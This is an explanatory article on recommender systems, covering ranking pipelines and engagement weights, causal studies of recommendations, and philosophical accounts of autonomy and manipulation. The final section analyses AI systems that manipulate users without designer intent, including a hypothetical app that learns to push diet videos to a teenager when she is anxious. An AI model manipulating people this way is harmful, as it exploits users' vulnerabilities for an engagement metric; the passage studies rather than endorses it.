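# User autonomy and manipulation in recommender systems

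## How does a recommender system decide what a person sees?

A recommender system is software that selects items for a person from a larger set and puts them in order. The items may be posts, videos, songs, products, news articles or other people's profiles. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, and the rows of suggested products on Amazon. These systems exist because the sets are too large for anyone to look through. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began to rank its feed, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

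Amazon launched the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Social media companies mostly adopted recommenders in the 2010s. Twitter, now X, kept a nearly chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) until 2016. TikTok, which launched that year, made recommendation the core of its product.

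### Four stages

Companies keep many details of their systems secret, but the general design is public. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) draws on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents to describe that design in four stages.

The first step is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. Moderation is usually done once for all users, while every later stage is personalized.

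Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that the person might like. Speed matters more than accuracy at this stage, so platforms often use a smaller, cruder version of the later scoring model. An item dropped here cannot appear on the screen, even if it would have scored well.

In the ranking stage, the system scores each candidate and sorts them from highest to lowest. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, because individually strong items can still make a bad list, such as ten posts about the same scandal or from the same account. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts from one author. The items that appear on the screen are called the "slate", and a separate recommender usually picks the advertisements between them.

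X offers the closest public view of a working system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the code that X published in 2025 backwards from the finished timeline. Each time a user visits the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user does and does not follow, and drops any older than 48 hours. A model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each post, and the post's score is a weighted sum of those predictions. The system then applies further multipliers. With the settings in the published code, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score.

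The stages have begun to merge. In newer code that X published in January 2026, a model built on the company's Grok language model replaces hand-made ranking features, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports a live test at Yandex Music in which one model did the work of more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking steps. Such models generate the identifiers of items much as a chatbot generates words. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) notes that they are still more common as candidate generators inside the older design. In either role, somebody has to decide what makes one item a better output than another.

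### What the system learns from

A behavioural signal is a recorded action from which a system infers what a person wants. Examples include clicks, likes, comments, shares, purchases, watch time and dwell time (how long a person looks at an item). The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) lists other inputs: survey answers, requests not to see an item again, user settings, judgements by human raters, profile data such as age and location, and in some cases a person's activity on other websites.

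Behaviour outweighs other signals because there is so much of it. Narayanan gives the example of someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years. If the average video lasts 20 seconds and the person skips half of them, the company has records of that person's response to more than half a million videos, far more than anyone would answer questions about in a survey. YouTube's researchers gave the same reason in 2016 for training their model on completed views instead of thumbs-up ratings.

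The models use these records to estimate how people similar to the user responded to items similar to the one being considered. Two people count as similar mainly if they engaged with the same items, and two items count as similar partly if the same people engaged with them. The estimates are rough for any single recommendation. Narayanan reports that people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

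The signals are also ambiguous. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) imagines a viewer who stops on a video for twelve seconds. The viewer may enjoy such videos or loathe them, or may have stopped scrolling because a spouse was talking. The log entry is the same in each case, and it also may not match what the viewer would want on reflection.

### Scores and weights

To turn predictions into an order, a platform needs a formula. Thorburn and colleagues give a simplified one, which Brown reproduces:

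Value = 1·Pr(like) + 3·Pr(comment) + 10·Pr(share) + 4·(expected dwell time) − 6·Pr(fake account) − 7·Pr(low-quality news) − 10·Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the predicted probability that this person will like this item if it appears in the feed, and the number in front of each term is its weight. The four terms with a plus sign measure expected engagement, meaning use that the platform can record. The terms with a minus sign estimate what sort of item this is and predict nothing about the person. The weights are illustrative, but Thorburn and colleagues found the same basic structure at all the major social media and news platforms that have disclosed enough to tell.

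Take two invented posts, neither of which carries any risk of being fake or low-quality news, and count dwell time in minutes.

| Term | Weight | Post A: prediction | Post A: points | Post B: prediction | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
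| Clickbait | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| Score | | | 1.56 | | 2.20 |

Post B ranks above post A, although the person is twice as likely to "like" A. If the clickbait penalty is raised from 10 to 30, B loses 1.5 points instead of 0.5, and its score falls to 1.2, which puts it below A. The order flips once the penalty passes 22.8. The posts, the person and the predictions are all unchanged. The only change is in how bad a 5% risk of clickbait is judged to be, compared with half a minute of someone's attention. More accurate predictions couldn't settle that question, so the weights are value judgements. The choice of unit matters too, because if dwell time were measured in seconds and its weight stayed at 4, the other terms would hardly affect the ranking.

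Instead of setting weights by hand, some companies let software search for the weights that maximise a single outcome, such as retention, the rate at which users keep coming back. The company still makes a value judgement, but in choosing the outcome rather than the weights.

In 2018 Facebook introduced a formula that counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. The following year it realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, and Narayanan suspects that this still rewarded divisive posts, though he notes that the leaked documents are not enough to confirm this.

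Outsiders seldom see the weights. In 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter had to publish the formula separately from its code because engineers change the weights too often to store them there. Under weights published that year, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. The 2025 code contains 30 weights, all set to zero as placeholders, and X has not released the live values. As Bekavac and Mayer point out, an auditor can therefore learn which kinds of engagement X predicts but not which it rewards.

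The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, but this did not necessarily multiply their readership by the same amount. A higher score leads to more views, which lead to more engagement, which changes later predictions. Only the company can measure the total effect on a post's audience.

### Choice architecture, and why no order is neutral

Behavioural economists had terms for this kind of influence before social media feeds took their present form. Choice architecture is the arrangement of options, including their order, number, labels and defaults. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that steers people without removing options or significantly changing their economic incentives. A default is what happens if a person does nothing. A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or pressures users into choices they might not otherwise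 make.

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) traces the term "dark patterns" to Harry Brignull, who coined it in 2010 for tricks such as "confirmshaming", where a website uses shame to steer the user's choice. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, defines dark patterns more broadly, as practices that materially impair autonomous and informed choice "either on purpose or in effect" (quoted in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, 2023). A design can therefore qualify even if nobody meant to mislead.

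In *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, Jesse and Jannach (2020) classify recommendations as digital nudges because selecting and ranking content determines what people can easily find.

There is no answer to the question of what people would choose without any such influence, as the economist Richard Thaler (2008) explains in *Master Class 2008*. He describes the head of a school cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what children eat. She has to choose some order. She can put the apples before the cakes or after them, or arrange everything at random in the hope of staying out of it, but even a random order changes what the children eat compared with some other order.

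A platform also has to put its items in some order, and it has far more of them. *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) explains why even showing the newest items first is not neutral. That order rewards the accounts that post most often and has no defence against spam. On Spotify or YouTube, a chronological list of everything new would be useless.

Any ranking of a long catalogue therefore influences what people see. Some rankings can still be better than others, and Thaler concluded that people who cannot avoid influencing others should try to do it well. But a critic has to compare a ranking with a specific alternative rather than with "no influence". The alternative might be a chronological feed, a list of the most popular items or last year's algorithm. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) uses independent advice as its benchmark and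 compares it with fifteen other objectives that might pull a platform's recommendations away from such advice, such as selling its own products or keeping users engaged.

### Separating a recommendation from the taste it matches

The effect of a recommendation is the difference between what people do when they receive it and what they do under an alternative. Measuring this difference is harder than counting clicks, because a good recommender shows people things they were already inclined to choose.

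*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves, notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. Counting clicks treats the recommender as the cause of the visit to the hat's page, but someone buying winter gloves may well have searched for a hat anyway.

In an invented example, a shop recommends a hat to 1,000 customers whom its model rates as likely buyers, and 100 buy it. Among 1,000 other customers who never saw the recommendation, 10 buy the hat. The recommendation seems to have produced 90 extra sales, but if 80 of the likely buyers would have bought the hat anyway, it produced only 20. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Taste influences both what the system shows and what the customer does, so the two are correlated even where the recommendation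 has no effect.

A randomised experiment separates the effect of a recommendation from the tastes customers already had. Suppose a shop uses a model to predict which customers are likely to buy a hat. The shop tosses a coin for each likely buyer and shows the hat only to those who get heads. Tastes in the two groups are then the same on average, so any difference in sales beyond chance comes from the recommendation. Platforms need a similar correction for their training data, because people pay more attention to items near the top of a list, and a click there partly reflects the item's position.

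Sharma and colleagues had no experiment of their own, so they looked for similar conditions in the browsing logs of 2.1 million Amazon visitors. They found more than 4,000 products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed flat. Because direct traffic was flat, a general rise in interest could not explain the extra clicks on those recommendations. Dividing the extra clicks by the extra visits therefore gave the rate at which the recommendations caused clicks. They concluded that at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them. The figure applies only to Amazon products that experience such jumps, but it fits with a randomised trial they cite. In that trial, on a Latin American shopping site with 600,000 users, recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9%, although by simple click counts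 recommendations generate roughly 10 to 30% of a site's activity.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor et al., 2025), a study at Netflix, compares the chance that a person watches a title after Netflix recommends it to them with the chance for an average user who got no such recommendation. It attributes 51.3% of the gap to selection, meaning that the people who saw the recommendation were already more likely to watch the title. Another 41.9% comes from targeting, because a recommendation influences those people more than it would influence the average user. The remaining 6.8% comes from exposure, the increase that a recommendation would produce for any user. Exposure alone still triples an average user's chance of watching.

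These percentages come from a statistical model of two million users' viewing, and they depend on the assumption that differences in what Netflix showed to people its system treated as similar were effectively random. The researchers, all Netflix employees or paid contractors at the time, checked the model against a randomised experiment and found a correlation of 0.86 between its predictions of how viewers switch between titles and the experimental results. The size of the effect depends heavily on what the current recommendations are compared with. In the model, engagement would fall by 16% if they were replaced with random recommendations, by 12% with a list of popular titles, and by only 4% with the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier.

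Experiments can also miss some effects. Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement in the short term but reduced it over a year, which a test of a few weeks would not have shown. When a platform assigns individuals to two groups at random, people in both groups still read, answer and vote alongside each other. An effect on public debate as a whole reaches both groups, so comparing them will not reveal it.

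## When is a choice made from recommendations informed and autonomous?

Philosophers call a choice autonomous when the person is guided by reasons and desires she accepts as her own. An experiment can show that a recommendation changed what someone did, but not whether the choice was autonomous, because a good friend's advice can also change what people do while they still choose for themselves.

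Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes wide agreement on the clearest threats to autonomy, such as brainwashing and addiction, but no consensus on why these prevent people from governing themselves. It is harder to judge whether recommendations do so.

To compare the accounts, suppose Nora opens a video app at ten in the evening, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and closes it at midnight.

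### Accounts of autonomy, and one evening on a video app

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as watch the next video, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the next video. For Frankfurt, people govern themselves when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. An addict who hates the addiction but takes the drug anyway is therefore not self-governing, while one who has no objection to the addiction is, even if the craving is irresistible.

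The two hours alone therefore don't show whether Nora is governing herself. If she spends them wishing that the next video tempted her less, she isn't. If she decided at 10.15 that she wanted a lazy evening, she is, and she simply dropped her ten-minute plan. She may also have no view about which desire she should act on. That is probably true of a good deal of scrolling, and Frankfurt's test doesn't clearly show whether such scrolling is autonomous.

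The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out two standard objections. The first is that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. If it means admitting that the desire is mine, addicts identify with their cravings. If it means approving of the desire, people never act autonomously on traits they dislike, which seems too strict. The second objection is that the account leads to a regress. Nora's upbringing, or the app itself, may have shaped her second-order desires as much as her first-order ones. If they need checking against third-order desires, those need checking too, and so on without end.

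Gerald Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) kept the idea of identification but added constraints on how it comes about, which he called procedural independence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, these exclude manipulation, coercion, unacceptable social conditioning and inner obstacles such as psychological disturbance, but don't limit what a person may value. Nora's autonomy therefore also depends on how she came to approve of her evening. Suppose the app hides the phone's clock, and at half past eleven she is content to carry on because she thinks it is half past ten. She passes Frankfurt's test but fails Dworkin's because her approval rests on a mistake that the designers arranged.

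It is hard to say which influences are unacceptable without assuming the answer. Vice (1999) argues in *Personal Autonomy* that some people satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly lack autonomy.

John Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, moved the test from the present to the past. He imagines a woman whose culture taught her that women should only ever serve their husbands. She moves to a place full of opportunities and stays with an abusive husband, because that is what she wants. Nothing stands in her way except the desires she learned. Hypnosis and subliminal messages make the same point in Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991): they do not stop people from doing anything, but cause them to prefer something. Christman therefore counts a desire as autonomous if four conditions hold:

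1. The person was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. She did not resist that process when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had.
3. Her lack of resistance does not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to it.
4. The judgements involved, and the desires that result, are minimally rational.

The test concerns how Nora's desire to keep watching formed, so she need not approve of the result. Christman compares falling in love, where a person's attitude to how it happened matters rather than whom they ended up loving. If a friend explained to Nora that the app recorded which clips she lingered on and then served more of them, and she didn't mind, her desire would pass the test. It would fail if she would have tried to counteract the process, even if trying would have been useless. Christman counts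 his own desire to sleep as non-autonomous on these grounds, since he would rather go on working and no knowledge of physiology will make him less tired. Tiredness also matters for Nora because it dulls reflection, unless she chose with a clear head to open the app late at night, knowing how such evenings tend to go.

A person can form a desire autonomously and later lose control over it. Alfred Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, points out that Christman's rationality condition covered only past reflection. Nora may have developed her love of cooking clips years ago without being manipulated, yet be unable to stop watching them tonight.

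On Joseph Raz's account, autonomy also depends on a person's circumstances. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises his conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. In *Autonomy and Options*, Stephen Wall discusses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed him and his mind works well, but he has no worthwhile options.

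Wall argues that adding an option can set back a person's autonomy even though it gives them more to choose from. Some options are "enticing", meaning that people tend to take them up once they are available, and some of these lead where people would not have wanted to go when they considered the matter beforehand. On this view, someone choosing among millions of videos might be better off with a smaller and duller selection. Wall also sees a drawback to such a selection, because people have an interest in being open to new things, and some new things are enticing.

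As Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously*, Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when someone uses it to pursue the good. On this view, two hours of piano lessons would differ in value from two hours of prank videos, even if someone chose both in the same way. Wall is more permissive about what autonomy requires, and holds that people can autonomously choose something worthless, provided they think it worthwhile and their will is their own.

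Relational accounts explain autonomy partly through a person's ties to others. On one version, people need self-respect and self-trust to form a point of view of their own, and others can prevent them from developing either. On a more demanding version, people are not autonomous while others severely limit their choices, even if they entered that position freely. Critics object that who counts as autonomous then depends on the theorist's own idea of an acceptable life. Nora's friends may arrange their weekends through the app's messages, so she would lose more than videos by leaving. After a few years of failing to stick to ten minutes an evening, she may also have learned not to trust her own resolutions.

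On all of these accounts, watching for two hours is not wrong in itself. The verdict depends on facts about Nora that are missing from the app's log, which records only that she watched for two hours.

### Brown's argument, and how well each half holds up

Brown describes two parts of being one's authentic self: acting on the desires one endorses on reflection, and understanding what one is like. He argues that recommenders work against the first but can help with the second.

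The negative half of Brown's argument is that recommenders learn mainly from behaviour, which is a poor guide to second-order desires. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued in the 1970s that someone watching a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. The twelve-second pause in Brown's example is ambiguous in the same way, so a system that learns from such pauses cannot track second-order desires. Brown concludes that such systems frustrate those desires by design.

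How serious this is depends on how the signal fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer stops on 30% of videos of a kind she endorses watching and 25% of videos of a kind she doesn't. If the probability that she endorses a kind of video starts at 50%, one stop raises it only to about 55%. But over a thousand videos of that kind, she would stop about 300 times if she endorses watching them and 250 times if she doesn't, and chance would typically shift either figure by only about 14. Random noise therefore averages out, provided the company has other evidence, such as survey answers, of which rate goes with endorsement.

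However, if she stops just as often for videos she does not endorse as for those she does, a thousand observations of her stopping are no more useful than one. If she stops more often for the videos she does not endorse, more observations will make a system that treats stopping as approval increasingly confident in the wrong answer. Brown's argument depends on one of these two situations, and clickbait suggests that they occur.

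Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song as evidence that people's actions differ from their considered wishes. Participants could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without any reward for doing so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them through the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would have chosen in advance, but it does not show that uninformative signals are the reason. A company that knew its users' considered wishes and ignored them would get the same result, and so might a maker of slot machines, which don't learn anything about their players.

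"By design" is also too strong. A system that cannot detect second-order desires will sometimes satisfy them anyway, as when someone likes football clips and is happy to like them. Companies also collect some signals other than behaviour, though they give them less weight. Brown's argument still establishes a persistent risk, which is greatest for material that attracts the attention of people who think poorly of it.

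The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to people learning their own minds from algorithms. Doyle argues that these systems make predictions from what similar people did, as insurers do, but that people should decide for themselves what they want. Brown replies that House never deferred to Netflix, because the recommendations only raised a question, which she answered herself.

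Opacity is a more serious problem for this half, and Brown raises it himself. He imagines Farah, a Muslim woman who thinks of herself as progressive and whose feed fills with material for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative and limits contact with her relatives. But the system may have relied mainly on her address in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, in which case she would be struggling against a trait she does not have.

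House's story shows that recommendations can prompt a true discovery, but not how often they do. Someone who draws a false conclusion from a feed may never find out. Research that Brown cites suggests that users' "folk theories", their explanations for what they see, are often inaccurate. The categories behind a recommendation may not match any group that people would recognise, such as a religion or an age band. For example, a recent purchase of a novelty sweater could affect recommendations more than age or gender.

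Brown therefore argues that the benefit depends on better explanations. "People like you watched this" would not have helped Farah, who needed to know whether "like you" referred to her viewing or her neighbourhood. He also notes that giving people more control could work against the benefit, since House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist if she had picked every playlist herself. He suggests that a platform could tell users which group's tastes theirs resemble, and then ask whether they want more of the same.

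### Three threats and a reply

Brown sees a benefit where *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) suggests more of a danger. Recommenders sort people into groups with shared tastes, and repeated recommendations can make those tastes more central to how people see themselves. Someone may come to think of herself as a fan of a genre that meant little to her before. If that happens, a feed is unreliable evidence of what its user was like to begin with.

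This reshaping of identity is one of three threats they describe. It concerns what they call internalist accounts of autonomy, such as Frankfurt's, which ask whether people act from motives they accept as their own. They treat it with some caution, because contact with other people constantly changes everyone's self-image. People also judge their own tastes badly, so a recommender's model of those tastes may sometimes be more accurate. The threat becomes serious, in their view, when a system exploits common mental weaknesses to steer people towards options that serve a third party, or takes up so much of a young person's time and attention that little is left for the rest of life.

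Recommenders can also threaten knowledge and critical thinking, both by spreading appealing falsehoods and by narrowing what people see until they rarely meet a reason to change their minds. This matters most on externalist accounts, where autonomy depends on whether people can recognise and respond to good reasons. On such an account, Nora's autonomy that evening depends on what would have made her stop. If a smoke alarm would have stopped her but an exam the next morning would not, she was responding to some reasons and not to others.

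The remaining threat, manipulation and deception, can damage autonomy on either kind of account, though philosophers dispute what manipulation is. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish being autonomous from having the right to be treated as autonomous. A clickbait headline that fools nobody doesn't reduce its readers' autonomy, but it still wrongs them because its author treated them as people to exploit.

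Recommendations can support autonomy. People have limited time, memory and attention, and a filter that removes irrelevant options leaves more of all three for the remaining choices. Autonomy also does not require freedom from every influence. Bonicalzi and colleagues reject the ideal of the lone individual who does "their own research" against the experts, because knowing when to rely on someone else is part of responding well to reasons.

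This reply is strongest where people state an aim and can check the result. On a rental website, someone enters a maximum price and a minimum size, and the site shows only the flats that meet both. This saves hours of searching, and the user can easily see whether the flats fit. Nora entered nothing, so the app inferred an aim from her past viewing. It saved her the effort of finding more of what had held her attention before, which may or may not be what she would want on reflection. The rental site could also abuse its position, for instance by putting flats that earn it a commission at the top, but its users could at least check those flats against their own criteria.

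### What "informed" could require

Nora knows roughly what each video is about as soon as it starts, but she may not know how it came to be recommended to her. Being informed about that could mean knowing four things.

The least demanding fact to know is that software ranks the videos, so what she sees is not simply what is new or what everybody sees. The second is the aim of the ranking. A recommendation from a system built to maximise viewing time deserves a different response from one built to find what viewers later say was worth watching, just as a shopper listens differently to a salesperson on commission. The third is the data. Farah went wrong because she assumed that the system had used her behaviour when it may have used her address. The last is what the system left out, which is the hardest to convey. No one wants a list of a million rejected videos, but a platform could state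 its exclusion rules, such as the 48-hour cut-off in X's published code, or show what the top of the list would look like under another ranking.

Christman was not writing about software, but his account offers a sensible standard for how much detail a person needs about how recommendations are chosen. She needs a description of the process that she is able to consider and that does not contradict a true description at a deeper level. "The app shows you more of whatever kept you watching" could meet this standard without including any code. "Picked for you because you love cooking" fails if the real reason was that cooking videos carry more advertising. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn of such explanations, which satisfy people's wish for a comprehensible story but misdescribe what the system does.

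Information is not enough for autonomy, since Nora could know all four things and still sit there until midnight wishing she would stop. Information may not always be necessary either. People reasonably follow a doctor's advice without knowing how the doctor reached it, but they do need some reason to trust the doctor, and the doctor's aim is a large part of that reason.

### The objection that nobody meets this standard offline

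Few people know why a supermarket put one cereal at eye level, or why an editor chose the stories on this morning's front page. Decades of psychological research also suggest that small features of a situation influence people's choices, and that people often invent reasons for those choices afterwards. Bonicalzi and colleagues accept much of this research, though they note that critics dispute individual results and methods. If autonomy required people to fully understand what causes their choices, almost nobody would have it in any setting, and it would be odd to single out video apps for criticism.

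The objection succeeds against an ideal standard of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ideal autonomy, which very few people may ever achieve, from basic autonomy, the minimal independence that most adults have and that entitles them to run their own lives. A test for recommendations should be close to the basic standard, requiring that a person had a fair chance to understand the selection and act otherwise. She need not have traced every influence on her.

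But the objection does not show that all influences are alike. Brown points out that when his partner asks whether she should take a new job, he can explain his opinion, and she can then decide how much weight to give his reason. Most feeds have no comparable explanation. A supermarket shelf has none either, but every customer sees the same shelf, so shoppers can discuss it and a journalist can photograph it, whereas nobody else sees Nora's feed. The same standard should apply to shelves, front pages and feeds, and feeds may meet it less well.

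### Conditions that researchers can test

Five conditions follow from these accounts. Each is a matter of degree, and Bonicalzi and colleagues doubt that even meeting all the usual criteria guarantees autonomy.

| Condition | What researchers can check | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether users can say what the ranking is for and which data it uses | The company may be the only one with the right answers |
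| Real alternatives | Whether another ranking is available, and what switching or leaving costs | How many options are enough is a value judgement |
| No manipulation | Whether a design stops working once people know about it | Philosophers disagree about the definition |
| Reflective endorsement | Whether people stand by the choice later, and act accordingly | Both behaviour and self-reports can mislead |
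| Ability to change course | Whether people who say they want to stop do stop | Failing to stop can look like a change of mind |

Researchers can measure understanding, alternatives and the ability to change course fairly directly, but endorsement is harder to measure. Wakeman explains in *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection* that the same behaviour fits several descriptions of what someone wants, and that asking people may not settle it because psychological research suggests they lack direct access to their own mental processes. The phone-limit experiment partly addressed this by letting people act on their wishes even when this meant giving something up. Researchers could also draw on Christman's test by explaining to a random half of users how the app came to show them what it does, then seeing whether that half begins to resist. A null result would be hard to interpret,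 because some people who want to resist will find that they can't.

The table leaves out whether people feel in control. Wall describes someone who weighs several options and picks the best, not realising that it was the only one available. The choice felt free, and he would have made it anyway, but when he learns the truth he judges that it lacked something. He could not have got a different result by deciding differently. Nor could a viewer whose feed happens to suit her perfectly but does not change in response to her instructions.

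A questionnaire can record whether users feel in control, but measuring their actual control requires changing an instruction to the system and observing the effect. A platform could give two groups of users the same slider for "more news, less sport" and connect it to the ranking for only one group. If both groups report equal control, their answers are no evidence that the slider works. People can also underestimate their control. Someone who has concluded from past evenings that they cannot stop scrolling may never open the settings page, even if a limit they could set in a minute would work.

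## When does influence by a recommender count as manipulation?

To influence people is to change what they believe, want, feel or do. Manipulation is one kind of influence. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Recommenders mostly do neither. They show people some items and leave out others, and philosophers disagree about when that is manipulative.

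The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) distinguishes what manipulation is from when it is wrong. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. For example, an interrogator may be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. If a feed is manipulative, that is therefore a reason to object to it, but other considerations can outweigh that reason.

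### Four accounts and their hardest cases

The influential paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. An influence is hidden if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting them. The weaknesses may be common to most people, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal, such as one person's money worries. On this account, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, even though it is good for customers.

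But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, repeats an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which a man competes for a promotion with a woman who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he makes no secret of why. She relapses and he gets the job. Klenk's online example is Zaire, a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she sees them, but they still make her doubt her plan not to have children.

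Susser and colleagues suspect that open temptation is usually a failed attempt at hidden influence, but Gorin's worker never tried to hide anything. Klenk adds that if discovery ended manipulation, whether a salesman had manipulated a customer would depend on how alert the customer was. This is a good objection to making hiddenness part of the definition, but hidden influence may still be what people should worry about most online.

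Robert Noggle's account, first published in 1996, defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone fall short of any of three standards: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and emotions should fit the situation. A guilt trip counts as manipulation even if the victim sees through it, because the manipulator is trying to make them feel more guilt than the situation deserves.

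Pressure is harder for Noggle to explain. For example, a teenager might nag for a new phone until a parent gives in. The parent believes nothing false and knows what the teenager is doing. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including acting against one's own better judgement. But the same nagging could work without inducing a mistake, since a parent may sensibly decide to buy the phone to get some peace.

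The legal scholar Cass Sunstein looks instead at how the influence works. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He includes "sufficiently" because nobody reflects on everything, but the word leaves some borderline cases open, such as his example of a website redesigned to draw customers to the most expensive products.

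Sunstein concedes in a footnote that judgements that are properly automatic, such as finding a food appetising, pose a difficulty. Someone who uses vivid pictures to change such a judgement may be manipulating, even though the judgement didn't call for reflection. This matters for recommenders because music, comedy and short videos appeal to tastes of this sort.

Sunstein has since changed the definition. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. As an example, he tells the interviewer how sad he will be if people dislike his book, and that he has two children and two dogs and doesn't know how he will cope. He may be exaggerating his sadness, but he applies the pressure quite openly, so the example is trickery only in a loose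 sense.

On Klenk's own account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness and later indifference because, as Klenk explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" suggested lazy people instead of schemers. By this definition, a notification is manipulative if its designers would have sent it even if it told users nothing about why they should open the app.

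This covers Gorin's worker and Zaire's advertisers, but also much else. Suppose a café owner paints the front yellow because yellow fronts bring in more customers. The paint tells customers nothing about the coffee, and the owner doesn't care whether it does. Klenk accepts that very many commercial dealings count as manipulative and replies that manipulation need not be wrong. The reply is consistent, but it means that anyone who shows that a feed is manipulative in this sense must still show what is wrong with it.

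Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will fit every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem.

### What "intent" could mean for a ranking system

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper focuses on systems that manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to.

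A system has an incentive to change its users if doing so would raise its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues use diagrams to trace how a system's choices affect its reward. If an arrow runs from the choice of a post to the user's later state of mind, and another from there to the reward, the system could gain by changing the user. A system has little to gain from what the user will be like in a month if it is rewarded only for the next click, and more if it is rewarded for total clicks over a year. An incentive does not prove that the system changed anyone, since it may lack the data or the power to do so.

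Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking users whether they are aware is an unreliable test of covertness, because they may be wrong about how the system works, and its designers may not fully understand it either. Researchers have to measure harm, like any other effect, against a specific alternative, and whether a change is for the worse is a value judgement.

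Intent is the most puzzling axis for software trained only to raise a number. Suppose engineers train a video app to maximise minutes watched. The app predicts that one teenager will watch a football clip for 1.2 minutes on any evening. It predicts that she will watch a diet video for 0.9 minutes on most evenings, but for 1.6 minutes when she is anxious, which appears in the data as slower scrolling and a later hour. The app therefore shows her football on most evenings and diet videos on the anxious ones. Nothing in the code refers to anxiety, and nobody at the company chose this result.

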